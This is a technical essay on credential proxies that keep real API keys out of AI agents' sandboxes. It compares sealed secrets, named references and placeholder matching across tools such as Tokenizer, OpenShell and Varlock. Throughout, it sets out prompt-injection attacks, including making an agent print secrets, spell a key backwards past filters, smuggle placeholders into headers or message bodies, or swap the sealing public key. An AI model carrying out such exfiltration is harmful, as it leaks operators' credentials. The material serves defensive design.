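Someone who steals a sealed secret can't read it, but if they can reach the proxy, they can use it as often as they like unless the payload ties it to a caller. The password in Tokenizer's example helps if the sealed secret leaks alone, for instance from a database backup. It helps much less if the agent's environment holds both, since a prompt injection that prints one will print the other. Changing the password also requires resealing the secret, because the password's hash is in the sealed payload.

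For applications hosted on Fly.io, the README recommends tying the secret to the calling machine. When one Fly.io application calls another through the company's internal network proxy, the platform adds a `Fly-Src` header that gives the caller's machine, application and organisation, and the time. The platform signs the header so that other programs on the network can't forge it. The sample code in *Fly-Src*, the announcement of the feature, rejects headers more than ten seconds old. A thief elsewhere can't obtain a valid header, so they can't use a stolen sealed secret.

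The announcement warns that an attacker who can make a trusted application send requests will get a valid header with each one. A prompt injection gives an attacker that ability, so tying the secret to a machine stops theft but not misuse by the agent.

Preventing replay completely requires a record of past calls. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker, a program similar to the proxy, that requires a sequence number, a one-time value and a timestamp with every call and ties each permission to one session. A copied message fails because the broker has already received its one-time value. Despite the system's name, the agent holds a handle rather than an encrypted secret. The broker keeps the secret and a record of the session, which a stateless proxy can't do.

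Cancelling a single sealed secret is also difficult. Tokenizer's README describes neither an expiry date nor a revocation list. Flowers called revocation basically impossible for her design "without some more thinking" and suggested three partial solutions. The operator can cancel the real token, which disables every sealed copy of it. They can change the proxy's private key, which disables every sealed secret. Or they can use several key pairs, so that changing one disables only one group of secrets.

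The same problem affects other tokens that a receiver can check by itself. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers either having tokens expire after about five minutes, so that the agent must request new ones, or running a service that reports whether a token is still valid. Both add delay. For sealed API keys, a short lifetime also requires a service that holds the real key and keeps resealing it, which brings back a stored mapping. Fly.io accepted the need for stored data to verify the macaroons, tokens with built-in restrictions, that protect its own platform. According to *Operationalizing Macaroons*, verifying one starts with looking up a random value in a database.

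An operator who wants to keep sealing could add a revocation list to the proxy. The list would store a hash of each cancelled box's decoded bytes, since different base64 strings can decode to the same bytes. If the payload included an expiry date, the proxy could delete entries for expired boxes. The list would be much shorter than a table of every secret, but every copy of the proxy would have to share it, and it would have to survive a restart.

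To rotate a real secret, the operator must seal the new value and replace every copy of the old sealed one, including those in saved sandbox images. With a named reference, the operator changes one entry. Sealed payloads can also outlast the version of the proxy they were made for. An early version of Fly.io's Tokenizer swapped the region and service names in Amazon signatures by mistake. Payloads sealed at that time have no field to mark them as old, and the proxy can't edit them, so Fly.io kept the wrong behaviour as the default. New payloads must include `no_swap: true` to get correct signatures.

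Theft of the proxy's private key is the most serious risk, because the key opens everything ever sealed to it. Suppose sealed tokens have collected in log archives and old transcripts for two years, and an intruder then copies the `OPEN_KEY` setting. They can decrypt every token they find and use any secrets that still work, from any machine and without following the sealed rules. Changing the proxy's key afterwards doesn't protect tokens that have already leaked, so the operator has to replace the real secrets.

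agentgateway (2026), a proxy for agent traffic, stores credentials in a way that limits this damage. It encrypts each stored token with a new data key every time it writes the token, then encrypts the data key with a second key. The second key only ever handles 32-byte data keys, so it can stay in a separate key-management service that the rest of the system can't copy it from. A thief needs the stored data and access to that service.

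A proxy that uses sealing could also keep its private key in such a service, but it would have to call the service for each decryption. A simpler way to reduce the damage is to run a separate proxy, with its own key pair, for each customer or environment. Tokenizer's configuration holds only one private key, so to change keys, an operator can run one copy with the old key and another with the new key until every holder has a resealed secret.

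Sealing with the wrong public key would be worse than any of these. If an agent can edit the script or configuration file that contains the public key, an attacker can get the agent to replace that key with the attacker's own. The next time the operator runs the script, it seals the real token with the attacker's key, so the attacker can open it. The operator should copy the proxy's public key from its start-up log and keep both the key and the sealing script where the agent can't edit them.

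### A dummy value and a local helper

An ordinary client library can't use Tokenizer directly. The library puts its key in a header such as `Authorization`, but Tokenizer reads the sealed secret from `Proxy-Tokenizer`. Tokenizer also requires the client to connect over plain HTTP, because it has to read and change the request, but GitHub's `gh` command-line tool and most vendors' libraries use HTTPS. The README assumes that a private network protects this unencrypted connection.

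The GitHub user timflyio, in *proxypilot*, solved this with two containers in one Fly.io virtual machine. The agent's shell runs in one, where `GH_TOKEN`, `OPENAI_API_KEY` and `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` all contain the word `dummy`. A small helper runs in the other and has the sealed secrets. When someone runs `gh` in the shell, the request takes this route:

1. `gh` reads `dummy` from `GH_TOKEN` and opens an HTTPS connection to `api.github.com`.
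2. A line in the container's `/etc/hosts` file gives the address of `api.github.com` as `::1`, the machine's own address, so the connection goes to the helper.
3. The helper creates a certificate for `api.github.com` and signs it with a certificate authority that the shell trusts. `gh` accepts it.
4. The helper passes the request to Tokenizer and attaches the sealed GitHub token.
5. Tokenizer checks the host and the calling application, writes the real token into the request and sends it to GitHub.

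The README for *proxypilot* includes the output of a session from July 2025. `gh` reported a successful login, `curl` reached Anthropic and OpenAI, and the two companies' Python and JavaScript libraries worked. One script didn't use the variable and passed the text `my_api_key` to Anthropic's library, and the request still succeeded. The combination therefore behaves like an overwriting proxy, and the value in the agent's environment can be anything the client accepts. If a program checks for `xoxb-`, the operator can use a fixed dummy value that starts with it.

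*TlsProxy*, the helper program, takes a list that pairs each permitted host with the variable containing its sealed secret, and rejects connections to any other host. A companion program seals a token for one host and ties it to one Fly.io organisation and application. To make `git push` work too, an operator needs an entry for `github.com` because it is a separate host. Git uses HTTP Basic authentication, so the operator would seal the encoded user name and token together and set the format to `Basic %s`.

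This arrangement exposes less in a break-in than a helper that holds real keys. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare design in which a container beside each agent stores the Anthropic, GitHub and Google credentials and adds them to requests. An attacker who breaks out of the agent's container and into that one gets the credentials. In *proxypilot*, the attacker would get sealed secrets that work only from the same application, and the private key is on a different machine. The drawbacks are that every request goes through a second proxy and that the Tokenizer has to be running.

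The two containers are not fully separated, because any container in the machine can read the sealed secrets through a local Fly.io interface, according to the README. An agent that found the secrets could skip the helper and send them directly to Tokenizer. It would gain little, because the sealed rules still restrict the host and the application. The author also suggests tying each secret to one machine, so that a copy wouldn't work even in another machine of the same application.

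### Few agent systems use sealing

Fly.io suggested the technique for language models in *Our Best Customers Are Now Robots* (April 2025). A user could let a model sort their email by giving it a tokenized Google credential, which a separate virtual machine would exchange for the real one. Apart from *proxypilot*, public examples of agents that carry sealed API keys are hard to find.

In the forum thread *Sprites + Tokenizer*, a user asked how to put Tokenizer in front of a coding agent. The attempt failed because the Sprite, Fly.io's sandbox for agents, was on a separate network and could not reach the private addresses where Tokenizer normally runs. Giving Tokenizer a public address would have connected them, but the README advises against it because the proxy will forward requests to private addresses for anyone it accepts.

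Fly.io itself chose a stored mapping for Sprites. According to Sprites' *Connectors*, the customer stores a credential once for the whole organisation and decides which Sprites may use it. The agent calls a gateway address with no key or placeholder in the request. Sprites explains that the gateway identifies the Sprite from Fly.io's identity headers and adds the credential. Fly.io says it chose this design partly because real tokens are hard to rotate and revoke when every Sprite holds them. Copies of a sealed secret are just as hard to update.

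Research on agents mostly favours storage as well. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes vaults that keep encrypted tokens apart from the agent's code, and reports that many frameworks still tell developers to put keys in unencrypted environment variables. *SUDP* (2026) uses public-key sealing for a different purpose. The user's device seals a permission that only the program guarding the secrets can open, and the permission contains what that program needs to decrypt the stored secret. The program accepts each permission only once, so a copy is useless.

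Agent platforms probably have little reason to seal API keys. A company that runs sandboxes already has a customer database and knows which sandbox is calling, so it can look up a secret with almost no extra work and delete it in one step. Sealing is more attractive when an application already keeps a record for each user, as Fly.io's did, and its developers want to add a proxy without having a second database to protect. It also suits an operator who has to pass a credential through a system that shouldn't read it, such as a shared configuration repository or another company's job scheduler.

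## How the proxy recognises a placeholder: collisions and guessing

A sealed secret carries its own list of permitted hosts and callers. With any other placeholder, a replacing proxy has to find the string in a request, work out which secret it stands for, and decide whether the caller may use that secret in this request. Mistakes can send the wrong account's key or put a real key where other people can read it.

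### The matching steps in order

Suppose an agent runs `git push`, and the sandbox's `GITHUB_TOKEN` contains a random placeholder. Git sends it to `github.com` in an HTTP Basic header. A careful proxy handles the request in seven steps:

1. Identify the caller. The proxy works out which sandbox sent the request and uses only that sandbox's placeholders.
2. Look in the permitted substitution locations. For this token the operator has allowed only the `Authorization` header, so the proxy doesn't search the URL or the body.
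3. Decode where needed. The proxy turns the base64 text back into a user name and password.
4. Match exactly. The password has to equal one of the sandbox's placeholders in full, including upper and lower case.
5. Check the destination. The proxy confirms that this secret may go to `github.com`.
6. Replace. The proxy puts the real token in place of the placeholder and encodes the pair again.
7. Scan again. The proxy searches the parts it was allowed to change for any placeholder still there, and rejects the request if it finds one.

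An early version of OpenShell did not check destinations for individual secrets, which its architecture notes from that time list as a known limitation. The proxy replaced a valid placeholder on every host that the network policy allowed, so if the policy let the agent reach an attacker's server, the agent could collect a real GitHub token there. NVIDIA now documents two separate checks. The network policy must allow the calling program to reach the destination, and the secret's own list must include the host, port and path. Even if an operator allows `uploads.example.com` in the network policy, a GitHub placeholder sent there gets a 403.

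The proxy should base this check on the server it actually connects to. The client writes the `Host` header, so an injected agent could put `github.com` there while connecting to another server. fnox, a command-line secrets tool, verifies the server's HTTPS (TLS) certificate and requires the domain, method, path and header to match a rule, according to fnox's *Credential proxy*. Docker's proxy doesn't swap in the real secret in plain HTTP requests, where anyone on the network path could read it.

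The real value can cause trouble in step 6. People often store a key in a file that ends with a line break. In HTTP, a line break ends the header, so whatever follows becomes a new header. OpenShell refuses to insert a value that contains a line break or a null character. It also prepares two copies of the URL, one with the real secret for the service and one with `[CREDENTIAL]` in its place for the policy engine and the logs. Otherwise, every Telegram call would write the bot's token into the proxy's log.

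OpenShell's final scan searches the finished headers for `openshell:resolve:env:`. It also decodes the request line and searches that, which catches a reference written as `openshell%3Aresolve%3Aenv%3AUNKNOWN`. This kind of scan works only if the placeholders share a fixed prefix. If they are key-shaped surrogates with no common prefix, the proxy can search only for the complete values in its table, so it will miss a damaged placeholder.

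### Four ways to match the wrong thing

Two secrets can end up with the same placeholder if, for example, an operator has separate Stripe test accounts for a European shop and an American shop and pastes the same `sk_test_` example into both entries. A table that maps each placeholder to a single secret keeps only the later entry. If that is the American one, European orders turn up in the American account, and every request returns status 200, so nobody sees an error. The proxy can prevent this by refusing to start if two placeholders in its configuration match. If the secrets go to different hosts, it can also look up the placeholder and the host together. Docker's built-in services can safely share `proxy-managed` because their proxy ignores the placeholder text.

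**One name that begins another.** A sandbox has two readable placeholders, and the proxy replaces each one wherever it finds the text:

```
Placeholders:         secret:API_KEY     secret:API_KEY_2
In the request:       Authorization: Bearer secret:API_KEY_2
After a careless swap: Authorization: Bearer <first real key>_2
```

The service rejects the mangled key with a 401, and its log of failed logins may now contain the first real key. Replacing the longest placeholder first fixes this example, but it fails in a sandbox that has only `API_KEY`. If a program there uses `secret:API_KEY_2` by mistake, the proxy still matches `secret:API_KEY` and inserts the first key. It is better for the proxy to read the whole name before looking it up, as OpenShell's grammar does, and to treat `API_KEY_2` as unknown.

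Placeholders of equal length avoid the problem too. agentkernel adds 32 hexadecimal characters to a fixed opening, so none of its placeholders can begin another. Its code loops through the table and replaces each placeholder in turn. Rust, the language it uses, visits the entries of such a table in an order that changes from run to run. A product that used the same loop with readable names would make this mistake on some runs but not others, which would make it hard to debug. The loop also searches text that it has already changed, so if a real password contained another placeholder, that part would be replaced too. That can't realistically happen with agentkernel's long random values. A proxy with shorter placeholders should find all the matches in the original request before building the new one.

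**A placeholder can match ordinary text.** An operator used to fixed dummy values might choose `test` as the placeholder for a project tracker's key and let the proxy replace it in request bodies. When the agent files a task called "Fix the failing test", the proxy replaces the last word of the title with the real key. Named references have a milder form of this problem, because an agent editing documentation about OpenShell will write valid references as examples.

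Short random strings are also risky, since images and other binary files are often sent as base64. In a megabyte of random base64 text, a particular string of four letters and digits has about a 6% chance of appearing (a million positions, divided by 64⁴). For a string of 22 characters, the chance is negligible. A distinctive opening followed by a long random part avoids the problem. Willison quotes Deno's placeholder, which is `DENO_SECRET_PLACEHOLDER_` followed by at least 15 hexadecimal characters.

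A plain word is tolerable as a placeholder if the proxy looks for it in only a small part of the traffic. Agent Vault, a credential proxy from Infisical, uses `__account_sid__` as the placeholder for the account number in the URLs of Twilio, a telephone and messaging service. This text is easy to guess or write by accident, but the proxy looks for it only in the path of requests to `api.twilio.com`. If a text message contains it, the proxy leaves it unchanged because the message is in the request body.

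If a surrogate matched a stranger's live GitHub token and reached GitHub without being swapped for the real secret, the agent would act as that stranger. This won't happen with truly random values. If GitHub had issued ten billion tokens and operators had generated a million surrogates, the chance of any match among 6 × 10⁵³ possible values would be about 1 in 6 × 10³⁷. The realistic cause is a person using an existing key as the surrogate, such as a colleague's token or an old one they believe has been revoked. Generating fresh random characters prevents this, and for GitHub, a deliberately wrong checksum rules out a match completely.

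### When the agent quotes its own environment

The most likely unwanted match comes from the agent's own conversation, which the agent program sends to the model provider with every call. If the agent printed its environment to investigate a failed login, every later call contains the placeholder in the request body.

When an agent calls a model provider with a key held by the proxy, the placeholder may appear in the conversation as well as in the `Authorization` header, where it belongs. The provider's host is on the secret's list of allowed hosts because the agent needs the key to call the model. A proxy that replaces every occurrence therefore writes the real key in both places. The provider may keep the transcript for weeks, and its staff or a later leak could expose the key.

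Worse, the model also reads the real key, which the placeholder was supposed to keep out of the agent's reach. An attacker can then inject an instruction to write the key backwards or with a space between the letters. A proxy that searches replies for the exact key will miss both versions, and once the text is back in the sandbox, the agent can send it anywhere the network policy allows.

The same danger applies to keys other than the model provider's. Docker lets an operator use a wildcard for a custom secret's host. A wildcard of `*.googleapis.com` for a Google Maps key also matches `generativelanguage.googleapis.com`, the address of Google's Gemini models. If the agent runs on Gemini and has printed the variable holding the Maps key's placeholder, the real key would go into the transcript as well.

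Docker's guide and its command reference differ on whether the proxy replaces a custom secret's placeholder anywhere in a request or only in headers, so they don't settle whether it would replace one quoted in a transcript. With Docker's built-in services, a quoted `proxy-managed` stays as it is. The risk of unwanted replacement applies mainly to providers that Docker doesn't support directly and to hosts that serve several purposes.

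Varlock treats quoted placeholders as routine and uses the opposite default. Its proxy replaces a placeholder only in headers unless the operator names another location. It leaves any copy elsewhere as literal text and forwards the request, so the service receives a string it can't use as a credential. The proxy also records the secret's name and the part of the request where the copy appeared.

Within the permitted locations, Varlock allows one swap per target. A second copy gets a 403, because the proxy cannot distinguish the genuine use from a copy an attacker added. The plain `header` setting counts as one target, however many headers the request has, so an injected agent could leave out the `Authorization` header and put the placeholder in a custom header that the service stores or passes on. Varlock excludes headers that are often logged, such as `User-Agent`, `Referer` and `Cookie`,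 and the operator can prevent this attack by narrowing the rule to `header:authorization`.

Request bodies have the same problem. A Hacker News commenter discussing Deno's sandbox asked whether an agent that creates a customer with the placeholder as its name would end up creating one with the real key as its name. It would if the proxy replaces text throughout the body. Masking the reply would hide the name from the agent, but the customer record and the next invoice would still contain the key. Varlock's documentation gives the example of an email service, where an attacker who can choose the text of a message can have the key sent to his inbox.

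Varlock therefore rejects a rule that allows the swap anywhere in the body unless the rule says so explicitly. Otherwise, the operator has to name a field, such as `body:client_secret`. If the placeholder also appears in another field of that body, the proxy blocks the request, because its replacement works on the whole body and can't skip one copy. This is safe, but it causes problems with a service that takes both the key and the conversation in the body. Once the agent prints its environment, the placeholder is in the conversation, and every later call fails until that output is removed. The 403 response gives the secret's name and where the proxy found the placeholder, so the cause is easy to find.

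Other products also differ in where they replace placeholders. Infisical, which makes a secrets manager, has a proxy that replaces every occurrence in the parts of the request the operator selects (path, query, headers or body). According to Infisical's *Proxied services*, that product is deprecated in favour of Agent Vault, though existing configurations still work. Bashkit, a shell interpreter for sandboxed scripts, limits its placeholders to headers, and dvergr ties each one to a declared slot.

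| Proxy and setting | Where it looks | A copy in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Docker, custom secret | Anywhere in the request, according to the guide | Becomes the real key |
| agentkernel | Headers and bodies | Becomes the real key |
| Infisical, body selected | The selected parts | Becomes the real key, unless the body is compressed or larger than 10 MiB |
| microsandbox, default | Headers, including HTTP Basic | Stays as text |
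| fnox | The header named in the rule | Stays as text |
| Varlock, default | Most headers, one swap | Stays as text, with a log entry |

Transcripts also go to other places, such as the trace store in microsandbox's example, where the upload should succeed with its placeholders unswapped. The final scan should therefore cover only the locations where the proxy may make a swap. If the proxy rejected every request that still contained a placeholder anywhere, it would block these uploads and most model calls made after the agent first prints its environment variables.

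An operator who needs body substitution for one endpoint can usually avoid trouble by limiting it to that endpoint's path, such as an OAuth login address, because agents rarely send conversations there.

### When a guessed placeholder is useful

Whether an attacker gains anything by guessing depends on how the proxy identifies the caller. If each sandbox has its own proxy and no other way out, the connection identifies the sandbox. Infisical's *Local Agent Proxy* describes this arrangement on a developer's computer, where one command starts a proxy and an agent together. On Linux the agent normally runs without a network interface and reaches the proxy through a socket file. A program there gains nothing by guessing a placeholder, as with OpenShell's named references.

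On a Mac, the same product lets the agent connect only to the proxy's port on the machine's own address. This stops the agent from connecting elsewhere, but other programs on the computer can usually connect to that port too. Network position then shows only that the caller is on the same machine, which may not be enough.

nono, a program that sandboxes agents locally, handles this by making the placeholder itself the proof. nono's proxy creates a random token for each session, and the client library uses it as its API key. When the agent calls OpenAI, the request goes to a local address that ends in `/openai/v1/chat`. The proxy takes the service's name from the start of the path, finds the header that OpenAI uses for its key, and compares the value there with the session token. If they differ, it returns a 401. If they match, it discards the token, writes the real key and forwards the request.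 A comment in the source code calls this check "the localhost auth boundary".

nono uses one session token for every service, so different secrets share a placeholder by design, and the path determines which secret applies. This makes the placeholder a bearer credential for the proxy. Anyone who has it and can reach the port can use all the session's services, within the endpoint rules. nono checks those rules before it checks the token, so a program without the token can tell which endpoints are open by whether it gets a 403 or a 401, but nono never attaches a key to its request.

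Other proxies verify the agent's identity separately from the placeholder. Infisical's shared proxy requires every request to carry the agent's short-lived identity token in a proxy header, and returns a 407 error if the token is missing or invalid. It then looks up which services that identity may use and repeats the lookup every 60 seconds by default, so revoking an agent takes about a minute. ZenML, which makes software for running AI workflows, similarly gives each worker a token for one run in the worker's `http_proxy` setting.

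Using an identity token separate from the placeholder reduces accidental exposure, but it doesn't stop deliberate theft, because a prompt-injected agent can print either one. Placeholders end up in request headers, crash reports, traces and conversations, and a good proxy deliberately leaves some of those copies unchanged. If the placeholder also grants permission to use the secret, the model provider's stored transcripts contain working credentials for the proxy. An identity token normally goes only to the proxy, which should remove it before forwarding the request.

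A thief who finds a placeholder in a transcript must also reach the proxy to use it. Infisical advises operators to keep the proxy off the public internet and to accept connections only from the machines that run agents. Handles that expire with the session, like sproxy's, are useless to a thief who finds them in an old transcript. However, PyPI's page for sproxy also shows the readable form `{{GITHUB_TOKEN}}`. If a proxy accepts either a name or a random handle for the same secret, a thief only has to guess the name, so anyone who wants to share sproxy between agents should test whether it accepts the name without the handle.

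### How many random bits are enough

Each random bit doubles the number of possible values, so 32 bits give 2³², or about 4.3 billion. A hexadecimal character holds four bits, so a developer who shortens a random hexadecimal identifier to its first eight characters keeps 32 bits. That is too few for a service with 100,000 live placeholders, because each new placeholder can match any of the existing ones.

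With *n* placeholders there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If *N* is the number of possible values, the chance that at least one pair coincides is approximately:

```
1 − e^(−n(n − 1) / 2N)
```

A set of 100,000 placeholders contains about 5 billion pairs. Dividing by the 4.3 billion possible values gives 1.164, so the chance that at least two placeholders match is 1 − e^(−1.164), or about 69%. If two match, one customer's request could go out with another customer's key.

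Guessing a placeholder is just as easy. An attacker who tries random values needs to match only one of the 100,000 placeholders among 4.3 billion possible values, so each guess has about a 1 in 43,000 chance of success. At 1,000 guesses a second, the first hit takes about 43 seconds on average. If the proxy treats the placeholder as permission, the attacker can then use somebody's account.

| Random bits | Hexadecimal characters | Chance that two of 100,000 coincide | Average time to hit one at 1,000 guesses a second |
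|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 69% | 43 seconds |
| 48 | 12 | 0.002% | 33 days |
| 64 | 16 | 1 in 3.7 billion | 5,800 years |
| 128 | 32 | 1 in 7 × 10²⁸ | 10²³ years |

At 64 bits, accidental matches are no longer a concern, but someone with a fast connection to a large proxy could make a million guesses a second, which would cut the time needed to guess a placeholder from 5,800 years to about six. At 128 bits, even a billion guesses a second would take 10¹⁷ years. agentkernel uses 128 bits from the operating system's random generator. A string of 22 random letters and digits has slightly more than 128 bits.

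If the proxy first identifies the calling sandbox and searches only its placeholders, two identical placeholders cause a problem only when they belong to the same sandbox. Suppose the 100,000 placeholders are split evenly among 10,000 sandboxes. Each sandbox's ten placeholders form 45 pairs, so 450,000 pairs matter instead of 5 billion. Even with 32 bits, the chance of a harmful match falls from 69% to about 0.01%. Guessing another customer's placeholder also achieves nothing, because the proxy doesn't search that customer's placeholders.

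A shared proxy can slow down guessing by limiting failed attempts. A limit of ten failures a minute turns the 43 seconds into three days, but an attacker with many addresses can get around a per-address limit, so it works better as an alarm. Where possession of the placeholder is the only test, the proxy should also take the same time to reject every wrong value. A comparison that stops at the first wrong character takes slightly longer when more of the characters before it are right, so an attacker could in principle use the timing to work out the placeholder one character at a time, however many bits it has.

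## When a placeholder is used without the proxy

A placeholder that reaches a service unchanged gives the caller no access, so the usual result is a failed login. The error rarely mentions a placeholder, and whoever reads it tends to look for a fault in the real key. There are five common ways to miss the swap:

| What happened | What the agent or operator sees |
|---|---|
| The client ignores the proxy settings | A 401 from the service, or a timeout if the sandbox blocks direct connections |
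| The placeholder travels in a channel that the proxy doesn't rewrite | The service's own login error |
| The host isn't on the secret's list | An error from the proxy, or a 401 from the host |
| The placeholder's session has ended | An error from the proxy, or a 401 from the service |
| Someone commits or deploys a file that contains the placeholder | Successful tests in the sandbox, then failed logins in production |

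Many proxies rely on the environment variables `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY` to direct traffic to them, but a program can ignore them. Node.js follows them only if the operator sets `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY` or passes a flag, and its `http` and `https` modules support this only from versions 22.21.0 and 24.5.0. OpenClaw sets that variable for the commands its agents run, but a library that opens its own network connection can still bypass the proxy. A client that accepts only certain certificates contacts the proxy but rejects its certificate and reports a TLS error.

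If such a client connects directly, it sends the placeholder and fails to log in. OpenClaw's list of permitted hosts applies only to programs that use the proxy, so OpenClaw treats the list as an extra defence and its placeholders as the primary one. A sandbox that forces all traffic through the proxy at the network level also covers clients that would otherwise connect directly.

A program may also keep using a placeholder after it stops working. OpenClaw's proxy password expires when the agent's run ends, so a background process the agent left running gets a 407 error, meaning the proxy login failed. A newer version of OpenShell's credential system lets the operator detach a set of credentials from a running sandbox, according to NVIDIA, but a program that has already read the named reference will keep sending it.

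### The Discord bot that never connected

In spring 2026, a NemoClaw user stored a valid Discord bot token with OpenShell and started a sandbox, but the bot never came online. The variable `DISCORD_BOT_TOKEN` contained `openshell:resolve:env:DISCORD_BOT_TOKEN`, as intended. A Discord bot sends its token to `gateway.discord.gg` in a WebSocket message called "identify". Under NemoClaw's policy, OpenShell did not decrypt connections to that host, because decryption broke long-lived WebSocket sessions. The proxy therefore passed the encrypted message along without replacing the placeholder. Discord received the placeholder as the bot's token and closed the connection with code 4004.

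The user then wrote the real token into OpenClaw's configuration file and changed nothing else, and the bot connected. The network policy and the token were therefore both fine, and the only difference was the text in the identify message.

Discord's *Opcodes and status codes* attributes 4004 to an incorrect token and lists it among the codes after which a client shouldn't reconnect. An operator who trusts that explanation will generate a new token, store it and get 4004 again. Generating the new token also breaks any other program that uses the old one. A client that follows the advice not to reconnect will stay offline after the operator repairs the proxy, until someone restarts it.

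The user proposed three fixes. OpenShell could decrypt the WebSocket and rewrite the message, give programs in the sandbox an address where they could request the real token, or put the real token in the variable and document the risk. The last two would give the sandbox a bearer credential. The address would be no safer than the variable, since a prompt-injected agent could call it too.

OpenShell chose to rewrite the message, as ericksoa (2026) described in *fix(sandbox): rewrite credential placeholders in websocket text frames*, an early draft of pull request 1286. The proxy checks the handshake that opens the WebSocket, then reads each text message from the client and replaces any named reference it finds. It does not change the server's messages. Many clients compress their messages, and the compressor normally keeps earlier messages in memory so that later ones can refer to them. The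 proxy accepts only compression that starts afresh with each message, partly so that no real token stays in that memory.

If a message contains a reference that the proxy can't resolve, the proxy closes the connection. In ericksoa's draft, it usually did this without a WebSocket close code, and the draft left OpenShell's maintainers to decide whether to add one. A client that loses a connection without a code often treats this as a network fault and tries again, so a misspelled reference might make the client reconnect endlessly.

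The user also said that the bot's WebSocket library ignores `HTTPS_PROXY`, so decryption alone might not have been enough. In May, NemoClaw's developers pointed OpenClaw's own proxy setting at OpenShell and tested the bot against a fake Discord gateway. The bot logged in, and the gateway received the real token instead of the placeholder.

### What proxies do with an unresolved placeholder

In April 2026, NVIDIA documented that OpenShell returned HTTP 500 for any request containing an unresolved placeholder, to keep the placeholder out of the service's logs and error messages. NVIDIA's documentation still gave that code in late May. By mid-September, it described a 403 with the reason `credential_endpoint_mismatch` for a request whose host, port or path isn't tied to the credential. OpenShell also rejects unknown, malformed and expired placeholders, but the newer documentation gives no status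 code for them. Operators whose monitoring watches for 500 should check what their installed version returns.

The change to 403 makes the failure easier to diagnose. A 500 normally means the server has a fault, so many client libraries retry it automatically, and a developer may check whether the service is down. Clients rarely retry a 403. However, GitHub also uses 403 for missing permissions and some rate limits, so the reason in the reply is more useful than the status code.

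21st.dev's *Security & limits* describes a proxy for hosted agents that drops any request still containing a recognisable placeholder after the proxy has made its changes, and returns an error to the sandbox. This keeps old placeholders from reaching a service. But if the check covers request bodies, it will also block model calls that quote placeholders from the agent's environment.

E2B puts its references in network rules outside the sandbox. If a reference can't be resolved, E2B still forwards the request. According to E2B, the proxy first removes the header that contains the reference, along with any header of the same name that the agent's code sent. The service therefore receives a request without a credential and may return a 401 or 403, which E2B passes back unchanged.

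A misspelled name, a deleted secret and a temporary fault in E2B's secret store all look the same to the agent. The failure can also look like success, because some services answer anonymous requests. GitHub returns public data without a login, at a much lower rate limit, but returns 404 for a private repository. An agent that gets the 404 might conclude that the repository doesn't exist and create a new one.

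Varlock's proxy, as the previous section described, forwards a placeholder as literal text when it appears outside the permitted locations.

| Proxy | What happens to the request | What the service receives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | The proxy rejects it | Nothing |
| 21st.dev | The proxy drops it and returns an error | Nothing |
| OpenClaw | The proxy refuses it and names the secret and the host | Nothing |
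| E2B | The proxy forwards it without the affected header | A request with no credential |
| Varlock, placeholder outside the permitted locations | The proxy forwards it and logs the event | The placeholder as text |

If a placeholder forwarded in a credential header is a named reference, it reveals to the recipient which secret the agent can use. The recipient's 401 also leads the operator to check a key that works, and it can set off automatic repairs. 21st.dev's proxy, for example, fetches a new OAuth access token after a single 401 from a service, and many client libraries do the same. Refreshing the token doesn't help if the service never received the real one.

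A rejection by the proxy avoids both costs, provided the proxy checks only the substitution locations and leaves quoted placeholders alone.

The error returned to the sandbox can safely include the secret's name, because any program there can already read the variable's name. Logs have more readers, and NVIDIA states that OpenShell's security event for a mismatch omits the secret, the placeholder, the variable's name and the query string. An operator investigating the event has to identify the secret from the destination.

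OpenClaw's error is the most helpful and the riskiest. For an OpenAI key sent to an unlisted host, it names the secret and the host, then prints the command that would add the host to the list. A person can use this to fix the problem in seconds, but the reader is often a language model trying to finish a task, and it may run the command itself. If the agent's commands can write to OpenClaw's secret store, an attacker could ask the agent to send the key to a new host, and the agent would find the command for allowing that host in the error. This would only briefly delay the attack, because OpenClaw fixes each run's permissions at the start and the new host would apply from the next run. An error meant for agents should describe the fix to a person without giving a command that the agent can execute.

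### Placeholders in committed and deployed files

Suppose an agent builds a small online shop and tests the payments successfully. It then copies its variables into a `.env` file, from which many web frameworks load their settings, and a developer deploys the shop with that file. Production has no proxy, so Stripe receives the placeholder. Because the placeholder isn't empty, the shop starts normally and the first customer's payment fails. If the variable had been missing, the shop would probably have stopped at start-up with an error naming it.

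Some placeholders work in production, which is worse than failing. Web applications often sign login cookies with a value such as `SESSION_SECRET`. The application both creates and checks the signatures, so no outside service rejects a placeholder. If the deployed value is `openshell:resolve:env:SESSION_SECRET` or `proxy-managed`, anyone who guesses the text can forge an administrator's cookie. Nobody can guess a random placeholder, but it may appear in the model provider's transcripts.

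This mistake is easy to make with a tool that replaces every sensitive value. Varlock gives the agent a placeholder for each item marked as sensitive, even if no proxy rule uses it, so a development server that the agent starts will sign its cookies with a placeholder. This is harmless on the developer's own machine. To prevent problems later, the operator can mark such an item `@proxy=omit`, which leaves the variable out, and have the production system generate its own value.

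### How the three forms behave outside the proxy

**Named references.** An engineer who finds `openshell:resolve:env:STRIPE_KEY` in a failing shop's settings can see that the value isn't a key and can find OpenShell by searching for the text online. But ordinary secret scanners ignore it, so they won't stop the developer from committing the file.

**Format-preserving surrogates.** The same engineer, seeing a value that begins with `sk_live_`, will probably conclude that the key has expired or been revoked. Replacing the key at Stripe doesn't help if the file still contains the surrogate. Someone who finds the value in a public repository may also start an incident response, revoking the real key, searching the account for fraud, and telling customers.

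Secret scanners can raise the same alarm automatically. GitHub's push protection rejects a commit that contains a recognised credential before it enters the repository. How a scanner treats a fake depends on how it checks a match:

- Some scanners compute the checksum. keyhog-scanner does this for GitHub tokens, so a surrogate with a wrong ending fails its test and one with a correct ending passes.
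- Some compare only the pattern. Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, looks for `ghp_` followed by 36 letters or digits and measures how varied the characters are. A wrong checksum doesn't help there, but Varlock's Stripe example, with its 26 zeros, probably has too little variety to cause an alarm.
- Some try the key. TruffleHog can call the service with a suspected key to find out whether it works. A surrogate fails, so TruffleHog reports it as unverified.

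Most services don't publish a checksum for their keys, so a Slack or OpenAI placeholder that passes a client library's format check is likely to be flagged by a secret scanner too. For many formats, GitHub sends a match from a public repository to the company that issues that kind of key, and the company finds no such key in its records. Nothing breaks, but in a private repository a person has to determine whether the key is real.

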